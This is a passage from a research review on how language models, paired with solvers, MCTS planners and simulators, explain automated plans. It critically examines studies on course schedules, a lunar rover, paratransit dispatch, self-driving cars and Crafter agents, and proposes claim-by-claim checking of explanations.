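The links made a difference only when there were five or more reasons. They may not explain the whole difference, because the two prompts also listed the reasons in different orders. Neither version was easy to read. The explanations of degree plans scored about 21 on an index that estimates the years of education a reader needs, although they are meant for undergraduates.

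The abstract states that the graph reduces errors, but the experiments measure whether an explanation mentions each reason, not whether it gets the reason right. The explanation that told students to take both Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming, when either would do, still received credit for mentioning that rule.

Turning the solver's minimal set of constraints into sentences can also make some of the reasons redundant. Two of the eight sentences, which say that Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming don't run in autumn, are true but unnecessary. If Programming Fundamentals is in semester 4, neither subject can come before semester 5, so Operating Systems Programming can't come before semester 6. It doesn't run in semester 6, which is in spring, and there is no semester 7. The solver's set is minimal as a list of equations, but each sentence about a prerequisite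 stands for several equations, including some the solver didn't use. An explanation must include all eight reasons to get a perfect score, even though six would be better for a student.

The method is fast enough for conversation. For the project schedules, the solver took a median of 3.3 seconds to find the clashing constraints, compared with 31.2 seconds to compute the original schedule. Planning again for every question would usually take longer.

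### With and without the solver

Vasileiou and Yeoh measured how much the solver improves accuracy, which none of the studies described so far in this section did. They tested TRACE-CS, a system that explains eight-semester schedules for a computer science degree. The system extracts the courses and semesters from a student's question and asks the student to confirm that it has understood. A solver then finds a minimal set of rules that excludes the student's alternative. Each rule comes with a short description in English, and a language model combines the descriptions into an explanation.

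In a 2025 revision of the paper, the researchers tested the system on 550 generated questions. They compared it with GPT-4.1 alone, which had the schedule, the course descriptions, all the rules and a few worked examples.

| Courses in the question | TRACE-CS correct | GPT-4.1 alone correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 56.0% |
| 4 | 100% | 52.0% |
| 6 | 100% | 46.5% |
| All questions | 100% | 54.1% |

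GPT-4.1 on its own also wrote explanations about twice as long (159 words on average, compared with 82), because it tended to list most of the rules instead of the few that mattered. It was faster, at 4.3 seconds per answer compared with 14.7.

The researchers graded the explanations themselves and do not mention hiding which system wrote each one. Lenient grading is unlikely to explain a gap of 46 percentage points, but it could explain a perfect score. A grader who checks whether the right rule appears can easily miss an "or" that has become an "and", as Lera-Leri and colleagues did. Even with strict grading, finding no errors in 550 questions would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%.

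The test probably leaves out questions where the student's alternative is just as good, because the method needs rules that exclude the alternative and in those cases there are none. A program generated the questions, so the results also don't show how often the system misreads what a real student types. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, and Vasileiou and Yeoh expected stronger reasoning models to narrow the gap. The study is still good evidence that, for a model of that generation, finding the reason was a much bigger problem than wording it.

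### Questions about every possible plan

Some questions concern all the plans that would work, such as whether an action is unavoidable or how many options remain if the user forbids it. In *Interactive Exploration of Plan Spaces*, Gnad, Hecher and colleagues (2025) present PlanPilot, a tool for such questions that they developed with an aircraft-parts logistics problem from Airbus in mind. PlanPilot works with facets, which are actions that appear in some plans but not all.

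Their small example has three plans:

- Unload the wing, then unload the flap.
- Unload the wing, load the aileron, then load the wing.
- Unload the wing, load the aileron, then load the wing tip.

Unloading the wing is part of every plan, so it is not a facet, but the other four actions are. The user can require or forbid any of these four and see which plans remain. Forbidding the wing tip leaves two plans, and also forbidding loading the wing leaves one. If the user instead requires unloading the flap, that single choice leaves the same plan.

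The answers hold only for the plan length the user has set. Suppose someone asks whether the flap has to come off the aircraft. It comes off in every plan of exactly two steps, in no plan of exactly three steps, and in one out of three plans of up to three steps. All of these answers are correct, but an explainer that leaves out the length will mislead the user.

PlanPilot requires users to type terse commands. Horn and Gnad (2026), in *A Natural Language Copilot for Interactive Plan Space Exploration*, added a ChatGPT-5.4 interface and called the result PlanCopilot. The language model sends commands to PlanPilot and describes the output. Its prompt gives a fixed sequence of commands for each common type of question, so that different phrasings of a question lead to the same computation.

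Ten volunteers, nine of whom had never heard of automated planning, used both tools to attempt 12 block-stacking tasks. Half started with PlanCopilot and half with PlanPilot. They completed all 12 tasks in an average of 16 minutes with PlanCopilot, compared with 9.5 tasks in an average of 45 minutes with PlanPilot alone, where the failures came from mistyped commands and crashes. The study shows that the language model made the planner much easier for beginners to use. It doesn't show how much the planner improved accuracy, because no group used a language model without the planner.

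Horn and Gnad found that the language model still made three kinds of error when a planner supplied the facts. In one case, it reported a number that did not match PlanPilot's output. When participants asked which action would leave the most plans open, it sometimes chose the wrong one, although it had the figures for every action. And when one participant switched to German, it confused removing the requirement to include an action, which leaves the action optional, with banning the action.

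Horn and Gnad describe these errors as rare and easy to fix with a follow-up question, but users have to suspect an error before they ask. They also write that a planner response backs every claim in a sample session, but at least one claim has no such backing. The language model suggests that moving a certain block has no direct benefit for the goal, which no PlanPilot command can test. It reached this conclusion by applying a definition from its prompt to the list of steps.

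### What the proof covers

The four false answers that the parent might have received at the beginning are a useful test of an explainer that has the conflict and correction sets. All four concern a plan that includes the shopping and the match but not the dinner.

| False answer | Does the solver's evidence contradict it? |
|---|---|
| The shopping takes up the evening | No. The evidence doesn't include the plan |
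| The kitchen is not free until eight | No. The evidence doesn't include the cause of the clash |
| Skipping the shopping would leave time for both | Yes. {C, M} is impossible with or without the shopping |
| The planner kept the match because it matters more | No. The evidence doesn't include how the planner chose |

The solver's evidence contradicts only one of the four. The prompt includes instructions to avoid the other three, but language models don't always follow instructions. If the evidence were a list of constraints, it would also help with the kitchen, because a reader could see that no such constraint was on the list.

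The solver helps most by checking the question's premise. It tests whether the alternative is possible and, if it isn't, finds a set of constraints or goals that rules it out. This removes the kind of error that GPT-4.1 made in nearly half of its answers about course schedules. However, the proof covers only the steps from the formal query to the formal answer, so errors can still occur when the question is translated into the query or the answer is put into words.

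A solver will answer any well-formed query, even if it isn't the one the user asked. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) shows how often this could matter. It tests translations of mathematical statements into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations by the researchers' own system, but only 57.7% of the translations were both accepted and true to the original meaning. Letting the system see Lean's error messages and try again raised both figures, but nearly half of the additional translations that Lean accepted had the wrong meaning. An explainer that keeps rewriting its query until the planner accepts it could run into the same problem.

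*FOL-Proof* (2026) examines translations into logic. On three standard sets of problems, between 66.1% and 73.6% of translations matched the reference, compared with 23.1% on a harder set. Of the 3,000 translations on the harder set, 1,288 were malformed. These are less dangerous than well-formed but wrong translations because a solver would reject them.

Both tasks are harder than matching a question to one of 19 known goals. They resemble translating goals that users state in their own words, a component that Fouilhé and colleagues switched off for their study. Newer models also make fewer of these errors. *Beyond Compilation* reviewed 54 translations that its LLM judge had rejected, all by two recent models, and classified only four as translation errors.

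A user can catch a misread question if the explainer states its interpretation. TRACE-CS waits for the user to confirm, and the conversational planner shows its interpretation before it answers. But in the conversational planner, the language model writes both the formal query and the plain-language version in the same reply, so the plain version can be right when the query is wrong. It would be safer for a program to generate the plain version from the query with a template. For the cook who wanted a snack while cooking, the template would have produced something like "You get a snack at some point in the day", and the cook could have seen the mistake.

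Templates could also word the answers. They are stiff, and they become unwieldy when there are many reasons, but a correctly written template can't add a false constraint or turn an "or" into an "and". In the user study, participants who had templates planned about as well as those who had the chat. Until someone measures how often the chat's wording is wrong, an organisation that cares more about sound decisions than about pleasant conversation has little reason to give up templates. If it does want the chat, it can at least print the solver's own sentences underneath so readers can compare the two.

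## Does it help if the language model can read the search record and re-run the planner?

A solver can prove that dinner and the match clash, but many planners can't offer such proofs. They simulate possible futures and choose the action that has done best so far. The reasons for a plan are therefore averages over simulations, and there is often little evidence about the rejected options. To explain such a plan truthfully, a language model needs to read those averages or run new simulations. Several research groups have built explainers that can do one or both, mostly for Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

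### Why a sampled search is hard to explain

MCTS builds a tree of possible futures, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current state and follows the tree, choosing an action at every state it meets. When it reaches a future that is not yet in the tree, the planner adds it, plays on from there, usually with random actions, and credits the result to every action along the way. Inside the tree, a common rule picks the action with the highest value of

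average result + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

N is the number of simulations that have passed through the state, n is the number of those that tried this action, and c sets how much the planner explores. The second term is large for actions the planner has hardly tried, so it never permanently abandons any of them. Most simulations still go to actions that already look promising.

*Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) gives the search figures for moves in several board games. In a position from MiniShogi, a small version of Japanese chess, the planner ran 206 simulations. The leading move had 31 simulations and an average result of 0.35, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). A weak move had 7 simulations and an average of −0.43. With c at √2, a common setting, the rule gives the leading move 0.94 and the weak one 0.81, so the planner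 would simulate the leading move before the weak one.

A user who asks "why not that one?" is therefore usually asking about the part of the search tree with the least evidence. In a game of Gomoku (five in a row), the planner had simulated one rejected move only five times, with an average score of −0.6, which is consistent with four losses and a win. A win in a sixth simulation would have raised the move's estimated chance of success from 20% to 33%.

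The planner doesn't always choose the action with the best average, either. The explainer that Kowalski and colleagues built uses templates instead of a language model. Its explanation to the Gomoku player gave the chosen move a 54.91% chance of winning and gave 95 other moves a higher one. It classed 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins. The planner ran only 4,671 simulations, and the chosen move took 1,111 of them, which leaves about 16 on average for each of the others. Most of the "likely wins" are presumably moves that did well in a few random games, so even without a language model, the explainer was overconfident, and its forecasts made the chosen move look like a blunder. According to the explanation, the planner chose the move because of a different statistic, which measures how well a move does whenever it occurs in a simulated game.

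Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, propose telling the user when the planner has looked closely at one action and less closely at another. Their sample answer includes the sentence "My uncertainty is therefore higher here." They also let the user explore the search tree down to its outermost branches, where only a few simulations support each estimate.

They also point out that two runs of MCTS on the same problem can build different trees and choose different actions, so part of the true answer to "why this action?" may be chance. This randomness also makes re-running the planner less conclusive than it was with an exact solver. If a dispatcher asks what would happen in heavy rain and the new run picks another vehicle, the rain may be the cause, or the planner might have picked that vehicle on a second run without the rain. Somebody has to re-run the original problem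 as well to find out.

### A rover plan that scientists can question

The fullest test of an explainer that can re-run its planner is the lunar rover study by Ho and colleagues. They modelled their simulation on VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for water ice near the Moon's south pole. The simulated rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites and survey at least 190 metres of ground. Drilling takes 5.5 hours per site, which leaves about 7.5 hours for driving and surveying.

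Several programs share the planning. One picks ten candidate drill sites by a weighted sum of the expected scientific value of the ice and the uncertainty about it. Another checks all 720 ordered choices of three of those sites and keeps the quickest feasible one. MCTS then plans the route between the sites and any extra points of interest, simulating drives at randomly varying speeds, and a path-finding algorithm finds the path between stops. A final step uses the spare time for survey detours. Because the drill sites are chosen before the tree search begins, the complete search tree doesn't contain the reason the rover drills at one site and not another.

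The language model reads a scientist's question, calls a tool, reads the result and decides whether to call another, but it does none of the planning itself. Five of its eight tools re-run the planner with a new start time, ice map, region, set of drill sites or order of visits. The others make a plan from scratch, add or replace points of interest, and simulate the current plan many times to estimate the risk of overrunning. The model can also search the mission documents and look up the planner's source code and data. Its instructions require it to take every factual claim from a tool or the question, use the scientists' vocabulary and avoid terms such as "reward function".

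The tools can produce real answers to contrastive questions. When the researchers forced the rover to visit the drill sites in a different order, the plan took 24.45 hours instead of 20.15 and broke the time limit. The risk tool provided information that no single plan contains. It simulated the original route 200 times, and 99.5% of the runs finished in time.

Ho and colleagues wrote 115 questions of the sort a science team might ask. Some compared possible plans, some concerned the risk of failure, and some asked for facts from the documents or code. The rest were ambiguous or impossible, such as a request to drill outside the map. Four versions of the assistant answered every question four times, with these results when GPT-5.4 was the language model:

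| What the model had | Faithfulness | Right kind of response | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 26.7% | 78.0% | Not applicable |
| Instructions | 56.1% | 33.7% | Not applicable |
| Instructions and planning tools | 72.6% | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Instructions, tools and documents | 90.9% | 79.1% | 46.8% |

Faithfulness is the share of factual claims that the simulation data and tool outputs support. The next column shows how often the model was right to answer, ask for clarification or refuse. Task success means the model called every tool an expert would have used, with the right values.

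The instructions alone doubled faithfulness, but they more than halved the share of responses of the right kind. Most of the questions called for an answer, so the model was presumably declining or asking for clarification instead. That is reasonable for a model with no plan to read, but it shows that a faithfulness score can rise because the model makes fewer claims. Adding the tools and documents raised faithfulness further, and the model went back to answering.

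In the full version, task success was only about half as high as faithfulness. Some of the gap is harmless, because the model can reach a correct answer with a different tool from the one the experts expected. The rest may consist of accurate reports on the wrong run. If a scientist asks about a 12-hour delay and the model enters 11, every number in the answer can match the tool's output. (The rise in task success from 20.9% to 46.8% is also partly automatic, since the version without documents couldn't look up anything that the expected answer required it to look up.)

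The 90.9% is a share of responses according to the study's abstract, but the methods section defines faithfulness as the share of claims within a response. If the figure is a share of claims and errors are independent, about 62% of answers with five claims would contain no unsupported ones.

### One usable judge and one unusable one

An LLM judge graded these answers, and nobody checked all of them by hand. The researchers chose a judge from a different company than the model being graded so that it would not favour its own style. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 graded each other's answers.

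To find out whether the judges were any good, Ho and colleagues labelled 50 responses themselves. Opus agreed with them 87.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 50.0%. Raw agreement can flatter a judge, because one that calls everything faithful will usually be right if most answers are. The researchers therefore used Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

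Opus had a kappa of 0.621, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. GPT-5.4 scored −0.095, slightly worse than chance. The researchers had decided to reject any judge below 0.6, so Opus barely passed. With only 50 labels, its true kappa could plausibly be between about 0.34 and 0.90, so the 90.9% is a reasonable but imprecise estimate. The large differences between the four versions are more reliable, unless the judge graded some versions more leniently than others.

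The full version with Opus as the assistant scored 65.3% for faithfulness, but the grader was GPT-5.4, whose verdicts had no useful relation to the human labels. The score therefore can't show that Opus was less faithful than GPT-5.4, though the researchers' own reading of the answers gives some support for that conclusion. When they asked how much margin the plan had under the 24-hour limit, GPT-5.4 correctly replied that the plan took 20.15 hours and left 3.85. Opus added a breakdown by stage and stated that the third drilling segment contributed the largest share of the buffer, 1.4 hours, a number no tool had supplied. A scientist looking for time to spare might try to take it from that segment.

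### Where the rover assistant still guesses

The researchers also reworded questions to see whether the full assistant's answers changed. Requests for a single fact, a new plan or a risk estimate gave consistent results. The assistant returned the correct figure whether the question used the term "buffer", "slack" or "remaining margin".

Answers to questions that began with "why" or "how" were less consistent. When the assistant was asked in different words how the planner weighs the amount of ice against uncertainty, it sometimes gave the correct formula, the weighted sum. At other times it incorrectly answered that the planner ranks sites by value and uses uncertainty only to break ties. A scientist who believed this would expect new information about an uncertain site to matter only if two sites were equally valuable.

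The tools help explain this pattern, because they can show what happens under a different start time or order of visits but not why the search selected one route over another. The ban on algorithmic terms may make this worse, because the planner selects routes partly by reward. None of the four categories in the question bank was devoted to "why" questions, although these made up most of the questions people asked about plans in the study by Krarup, Krivic and colleagues. The 90.9% may therefore overstate how faithfully the assistant would answer the questions that matter most.

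Other failures concerned planner features that the retrieved documents didn't mention. One was tacking, in which the rover zigzags because the low sun interferes with its cameras when it drives straight towards or away from the light. Someone who sees the zigzag on a map will naturally ask about it. The assistant could look up source files, but access to the code evidently wasn't enough for it to explain tacking. Adding a paragraph about tacking to the documents would be easy. Finding all the other gaps is harder, though the unsupported answers indicate which topics are missing.

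### Fixed questions for a transit dispatcher

Experts can decide in advance what evidence each kind of question needs, instead of letting the language model choose it. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach for paratransit, a service in which passengers book rides in shared vehicles. When a passenger requests a ride, MCTS assigns them to a vehicle, and the dispatcher may want to know why it didn't choose a closer one.

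In this first version, dispatchers fill in the blanks of ready-made questions, and a program turns each question into a formula. "Will the passenger arrive on time?" becomes

AG(estimated arrival ≤ requested arrival + allowance)

where A means "in every simulated future" and G means "at every step". The program checks the formula throughout the tree and records each violation and its size. If the question concerns a vehicle that the search hardly considered, the program finds the neglected branch and runs more simulations from there. Templates word the answer.

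Even here the wording can mislead. In one sample answer, the passenger may face a delay averaging 23 minutes (range 19 to 27), and the vehicle misses the requested time in about 10% of cases. The 23 minutes is an average over late arrivals only, but a dispatcher could easily take it as the expected delay. If the other arrivals are on time, the average over all the simulated futures is about 2 minutes. The program also counts violations in every branch of the tree, including branches that follow later decisions the planner tried but would not make.

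In a survey, 82 people rated these explanations above a map and above a picture of the search tree. The advantage held for participants who knew MCTS and for those who did not. The ratings covered qualities such as how complete an explanation seemed, which people can't judge well without knowing what it leaves out.

*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ready-made questions with language models, so a dispatcher can type any question. The designers later named the framework LogiEx. A language model sorts each question into one of 26 types that the researchers defined by hand. Each type has its own examples of how to turn a question into variables and logic. Programs then compute the evidence, which may be a single number from the tree, an average over many simulated futures or a logical comparison of two branches, and a language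 model writes the answer. For general questions about how the planner works, the framework searches a knowledge base of about 3,000 words in 34 passages and gives the model only the passages that are relevant enough to the question.

The researchers wrote 620 questions with reference answers and ran each one three times. They graded the output with FactCC, an automatic classifier built to check whether summaries are consistent with their source text.

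| Language model | Alone | With the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, first answer | 25.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.1, three answers | 34.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o, first answer | 42.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o, three answers | 51.2% | 81.4% |

GPT-4o's first answers scored about 17 percentage points higher than Llama's when the models worked alone, but only 4 points higher with the framework. This suggests that the computed evidence mattered more than the choice of language model. The comparison is imperfect because the paper at one point lists the framework's model as GPT-4, not GPT-4o. The paper also doesn't specify how much of the search tree the models had when they worked alone, and a model without the tree was bound to do badly.

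With the framework, more than a quarter of first answers still failed the check. Some of these may be good answers that the classifier rejected, and others may come from questions sorted into the wrong type or from careless wording. The higher scores for three answers presumably count a question as passed if any of the three passes. If so, the GPT version's first answer failed and a later one passed for about 9% of questions, but a dispatcher sees only one answer.

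The full version, in *LogiEx* (2026), adds "what if" questions that start a new search under the user's conditions. In a user study, practitioners preferred its explanations to the alternatives. But the types, variables and formulas are still specific to one planning model. If the transit agency introduces a new rule about wheelchair spaces, somebody has to write a variable for it before the explainer can properly answer questions about it.

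### Reading the tree without templates

Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, try to do without this preparation. Their system doesn't need logic written for the particular problem. It saves the whole search tree, with the visit count and estimated value of every branch. Llama 3.3 70B reads the user's question and extracts its type and the state, action or path it refers to. The system then checks whether the tree holds enough evidence for an answer. If not, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant branch instead of starting again, and the language model writes an explanation from the resulting figures.

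The researchers tested this on 21 questions about Frozen Lake, the slippery grid with holes. The model extracted the right type of question in 18 cases, the right state in 20 and the right path in 19, but the right action in only 15. The check for sufficient evidence was correct in all 21. Because that check combines fixed rules with human involvement, we can infer little from it about whether a language model could recognise on its own that it lacks evidence. The researchers did not evaluate the expansion step separately, reasoning that the earlier steps determine where to expand. But if those steps get the action wrong, the planner will run its extra simulations on the wrong branch, and the answer will be well supported but address a question the user didn't ask.

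The researchers checked each explanation for key items, such as the action the agent chose, the action the user asked about and some evidence of risk. Fifteen of the 21 explanations passed every check, but the checks show only that an explanation mentions an item, not that it gets the item right. The counts for individual items differ slightly between the paper's text and its table.

The paper's sample explanation shows why that matters, because it gives two different risk rates for the same move. The agent is in state 6 and chooses to move left. According to the explanation, the agent rejected moving down because of a high risk rate, 34.1%. A few lines later, the explanation gives the risk rate for moving down as 78.4%. Moving left has a risk rate of 58.4%, so if the first figure were right, the agent would have rejected the safer move for being too risky. The researchers criticise the explanation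 for its length and for ignoring the fourth possible move, up, but do not mention the contradiction.

The 34.1% risk is the wrong figure, assuming the researchers used the standard four-by-four map. State 6 has holes to its left and right. Under the game's rules, a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other with equal probability. An agent that tries to move down from state 6 therefore has a two-in-three chance of falling into a hole on that step alone.

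The map also shows that an explanation can be faithful to the search record and still mislead. An agent that tries to move left goes up, down or into a hole, each with a probability of one third, and the same is true of an agent that tries to move right, so the two moves are equally good. The search gave them average values of −0.733 and −0.761, but the difference is due to chance in the simulations, and another run could have favoured right. The explanation correctly reports the planner's figures when it cites the lower risk and higher value of moving left, but a reader will wrongly conclude that left is safer. As with the student who asked why a course was not in semester 3, the user needs to know that the options were equally good or nearly so.

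A program can detect many cases in which two moves may be equally good. The prototype by Baier and Kaisers compares moves by confidence intervals, which show how far an average might be off, and can report that a second move "could very well be equal" to the best one. A language model that receives two averages without their uncertainty may invent a reason for a difference that could be due to chance.

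### Letting the model run experiments

The language model can propose its own experiments instead of reading a record. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to self-driving cars in a system called AXIS. The model can query a traffic simulator for what a vehicle was doing at a given moment, or have the simulator add a vehicle, remove one or make one act differently. It revises its explanation after each experiment, for up to ten rounds.

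In one scenario, a car cuts in front of the self-driving car and then brakes to turn right, and the self-driving car moves into the left lane. Given only a description of the scene, GPT-4.1 explained the lane change by saying that the other car had moved ahead and created space. In an AXIS run on this scenario, the simulator removes the other car, and the self-driving car stays in its lane. The simulator then forces the self-driving car to stay behind the other car, which makes the drive less safe and less efficient. These experiments show that the self-driving car changed lanes because the other car was in the way.

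The researchers ran AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios. Another model, Claude 3.5, graded the explanations against an expert's account and used them to predict where the vehicle was heading and what it would do next. Each cell below gives the result for the model alone, then with AXIS.

| Language model | Correctness, 1 to 5 | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
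| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, 3.23 | 59%, 73% | 59%, 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, 3.18 | 50%, 73% | 59%, 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14, 3.59 | 45%, 64% | 27%, 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59, 4.23 | 55%, 68% | 59%, 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, 4.00 | 50%, 50% | 59%, 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS because the researchers used the explanation from whichever round the judge had scored highest, while the model alone had a single attempt. In real use, nobody would know which round was best. The percentages are consistent with a set of 22 questions, in which case a gain of 14 points is only three more correct predictions. Three of the five models scored lower on next-action prediction with AXIS than without it, and two of those fell below the 53% that the judge achieved with no explanation. No human readers took part, and nobody has compared the judge with human labels, so the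 rover study's experience with GPT-5.4 gives some reason to doubt its scores.

AXIS did worst where the language model did not propose the right experiment. In those cases, the simulator's results can be accurate without revealing the real cause. In one scenario, a car with right of way stops for no visible reason. The self-driving car infers that a vehicle must be hidden behind a building, and stops too. In scenarios like this, the models either overlooked the hidden vehicle or assumed that all the other vehicles were hidden. When another driver behaved irrationally, the models never tested irrational behaviour, apparently because they assumed that everyone follows the rules.

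### How much to leave to the language model

These systems differ in who decides what to compute. In LogiEx, experts decide this in advance for each type of question. The rover assistant chooses among eight tools, AXIS designs its own experiments using four kinds of command, and the template-free system decides which part of the tree a question concerns. Leaving more decisions to the language model reduces the work needed to cover a new problem, but creates more ways to compute something irrelevant. The studies can't show which balance works best because they used different problems, language models and measures. For example, a faithfulness of 90.9% on rover questions can't be compared directly with a FactCC score of 72.1% on transit questions.

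Hand-built control makes the most sense where the same questions recur and the rules seldom change. A transit agency that answers "will I be late?" hundreds of times a day has good reason to define that question once, test it thoroughly and fix its misleading average. The scientists planning a rover's day change maps, sites and start times constantly, so they would soon need to ask questions that a fixed list doesn't cover. General tools are more useful to them, provided the assistant shows which tool it ran and with what values. A scientist could then notice, for example, that it had planned for a delay of 11 hours instead of 12.

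In either setting, an ordinary program can make some decisions instead of the language model. It can check how many simulations support a figure, extend the search when there are too few, and leave two actions unranked when their averages are too close. It can also repeat the original search, though none of these studies reports doing so routinely to answer questions. If 20 runs on the frozen lake chose left 11 times and right 9 times, the answer to "why left?" would be that the planner chose the two about equally often, and the language model would only have to put that into words.

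## How can each statement be checked before the reader sees it?

A language model can misreport a planner's correct answer, so the finished text needs to be checked too. Maes and colleagues suggested a program that would pick out each statement in a recommender system's explanation and score the share that is true, but they did not build it. Other researchers have since tested parts of the idea on game-playing agents and on records of financial processes. No published study seems to have tested the whole procedure on explanations of plans, so what follows is partly a proposal.

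### Splitting a paragraph into claims

The procedure starts by splitting the explanation into claims that a program can test one at a time. "Dinner is out because cooking and the match clash" makes three: dinner is not in the plan, cooking and the match clash, and the clash is the reason. The program then works through the list:

1. Trace every number and name to the plan, the planning model, the search record or a supplied document.
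2. Turn each claim about the plan or its rules into a query, and look up the answer.
3. Test each "otherwise" by planning again with the alternative forced in.
4. Test each "because" by changing the condition it names and planning again.
5. Delete or correct the claims that fail, and withhold the explanation if too little remains.

The paragraph below is a made-up example. The parent's plan has shopping first and the match in the evening, and the parent has asked why it leaves out dinner. The planning model puts both cooking and the match in the evening but doesn't specify how many minutes cooking takes.

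> Dinner is not in the plan because cooking and the match both need the evening. Cooking takes 90 minutes. If you skipped the shopping, there would be time for both. Or you could keep the shopping and still cook this evening.

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner is not in the plan | Read the plan | True |
| Cooking and the match both need the evening | Look up both in the planning model | True |
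| That is why dinner is out | Move the match to the free morning and require all three goals | A plan now exists, so the reason holds |
| Cooking takes 90 minutes | Search for the number | No source, so delete it |
| Skipping the shopping would leave time for both | Require only dinner and the match | No plan exists, so correct it |
| You can keep the shopping and still cook | Require shopping and dinner | A plan exists, so the claim passes |

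This takes three planner runs. The test of the reason also depends on no plan achieving all three goals while the match stays in the evening. Confirming that takes no extra run, because dinner and the match clash with or without the shopping. An explainer that already has the conflict sets needs only the run with the match moved.

The last claim passes and still misleads, because the plan with shopping and dinner has no match. To catch this, the program has to ask something the sentence doesn't raise, namely what the parent would lose. One possible rule is that whenever the text offers an alternative, it must name every goal that the current plan meets and the alternative can't. After the corrections, the paragraph would read:

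> Dinner is not in the plan because cooking and the match both need the evening. Skipping the shopping would not change that. You could cook this evening if you gave up the match.

Even this version doesn't mention that the planner kept the match because the parent insisted on it. A checklist for "why not?" answers could also require that reason, but someone has to decide what goes on the list.

### What the checks cost and what they miss

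| Check | Catches | Misses | Planner runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing numbers and names | Invented figures and constraints | A real figure attached to the wrong thing | None |
| Querying the plan or planning model | Misstated steps and rules | Errors in turning the sentence into a query | None |
| Re-planning for "otherwise" | False alternatives | Better alternatives that the text never mentions | One per claim |
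| Changing the condition for "because" | Reasons that made no difference | A real reason, if a second one has the same effect | Up to two per claim |
| Listing the goals lost | Unmentioned sacrifices | Losses that are not goals, such as a rushed evening | None if earlier runs cover it, otherwise one per alternative |

The "because" test can reject a real reason or give a reason too much credit. Suppose the oven is also broken. Moving the match to the morning would not make dinner possible, so the test would reject the clash as a reason even though it is one. To detect that, the program would have to change both conditions together. Suppose instead that moving the match also frees the only car, which the parent needs to fetch the ingredients. The test would then attribute the whole effect to the clash, when it was partly due to the car.

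The test cannot check vague causal language. If an explainer writes that dinner is ruled out "given how busy the day is", the program has no condition to change. The safest rule is to reject any reason that does not name a condition in the planning model. Emphasis is harder to check, because a text can list only true reasons and still put a trivial one first. Krarup and colleagues score a condition by the share of the cost gap that disappears when it is deleted. This score could rank the reasons, but it needs two more runs for each one.

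Lera-Leri and colleagues' solver took about 31 seconds to compute a typical project schedule, so three such runs in sequence would add about a minute and a half to an answer. A planner that relies on random simulations would need several runs for each test.

When a stated reason fails, a program can look for a real one. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) define the task as finding the smallest changes to a planning problem that would allow a plan with a desired property. For the parent, the property is "contains dinner and the match", and one answer is to move the match. They prove that finding such changes is often only as hard as finding a plan. This result describes how difficulty grows with problem size, not running time, but it suggests that a planner that can handle the original problem may also be able to find these changes.

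### The closest tested system

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system that follows most of these steps. It explains agents that play Crafter, a Minecraft-like game where the player gathers resources, makes tools and meets monsters. The researchers trained one agent with a reward for finding diamonds, one with a reward for collecting items, and one with a penalty for attacking monsters. Two agents can therefore make the same move for different reasons, and general knowledge of the game isn't enough to tell which reason applies.

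A language model drafts an explanation and splits it into claims. It tests the doubtful ones by editing the game state and rerunning the agent, up to three times per claim. For example, to test the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it was searching for iron, the model can remove the iron from the map. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, that is evidence against the claim. The model then writes a final version, keeping the claims that passed, dropping or rewriting those that failed, and leaving out or hedging the rest.

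To score an explanation, the researchers had a language model derive five predictions from it about what the agent would do in altered states, then ran the agent to see which came true. Across 41 questions, 46% of the predictions were right when the explanation had been checked and 17% when it had not. Accuracy rose most on "why" questions, from 13% to 54%. When the model reflected on its draft without running any tests, accuracy was only 18%, almost the same as with no check.

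The size of the gain is less certain. The check and the score both work by editing the state, so an explanation that reports the results of such edits probably makes the predictions easy. The researchers also didn't include a control in which the model ran the agent just as often without testing particular claims, so part of the gain may come from knowing more about the agent rather than from removing false statements. When they applied the system to predictions about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the check made no difference (70% with it and 71% without). These tasks are familiar, and a language model can often use general knowledge to guess what the predictor will do. The study had no human participants, and the system doesn't check the final version for errors introduced by the rewriting.

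The check increased the text the language model had to process from about 14,900 to 38,700 tokens (word fragments) per question. For a planner, the tests themselves would take more computation than the extra text, because each test of a plan may need a new search, while a test in Crafter needs only one decision from an already trained agent.

### Translating the sentence back

A language model that turns a claim into a query already has access to the explanation's intended meaning, and may write a query that fits that meaning rather than the wording. Back-translation guards against this by having one program write an explanation from formal evidence and another try to reconstruct the evidence from the explanation alone. An ordinary program then compares the reconstruction with the original. This should catch GPT-4o's error about the degree rules, because the reconstructed rule would have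 an "and" where the original has an "or".

Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, tested this on 420 certificates, machine-checkable records of whether a financial compliance process has some property. One kind of certificate is a path of steps from a starting state to a target, which is much like a plan. They score each explanation in two ways:

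soundness = facts in both versions ÷ facts in the reconstruction

completeness = facts in both versions ÷ facts in the original

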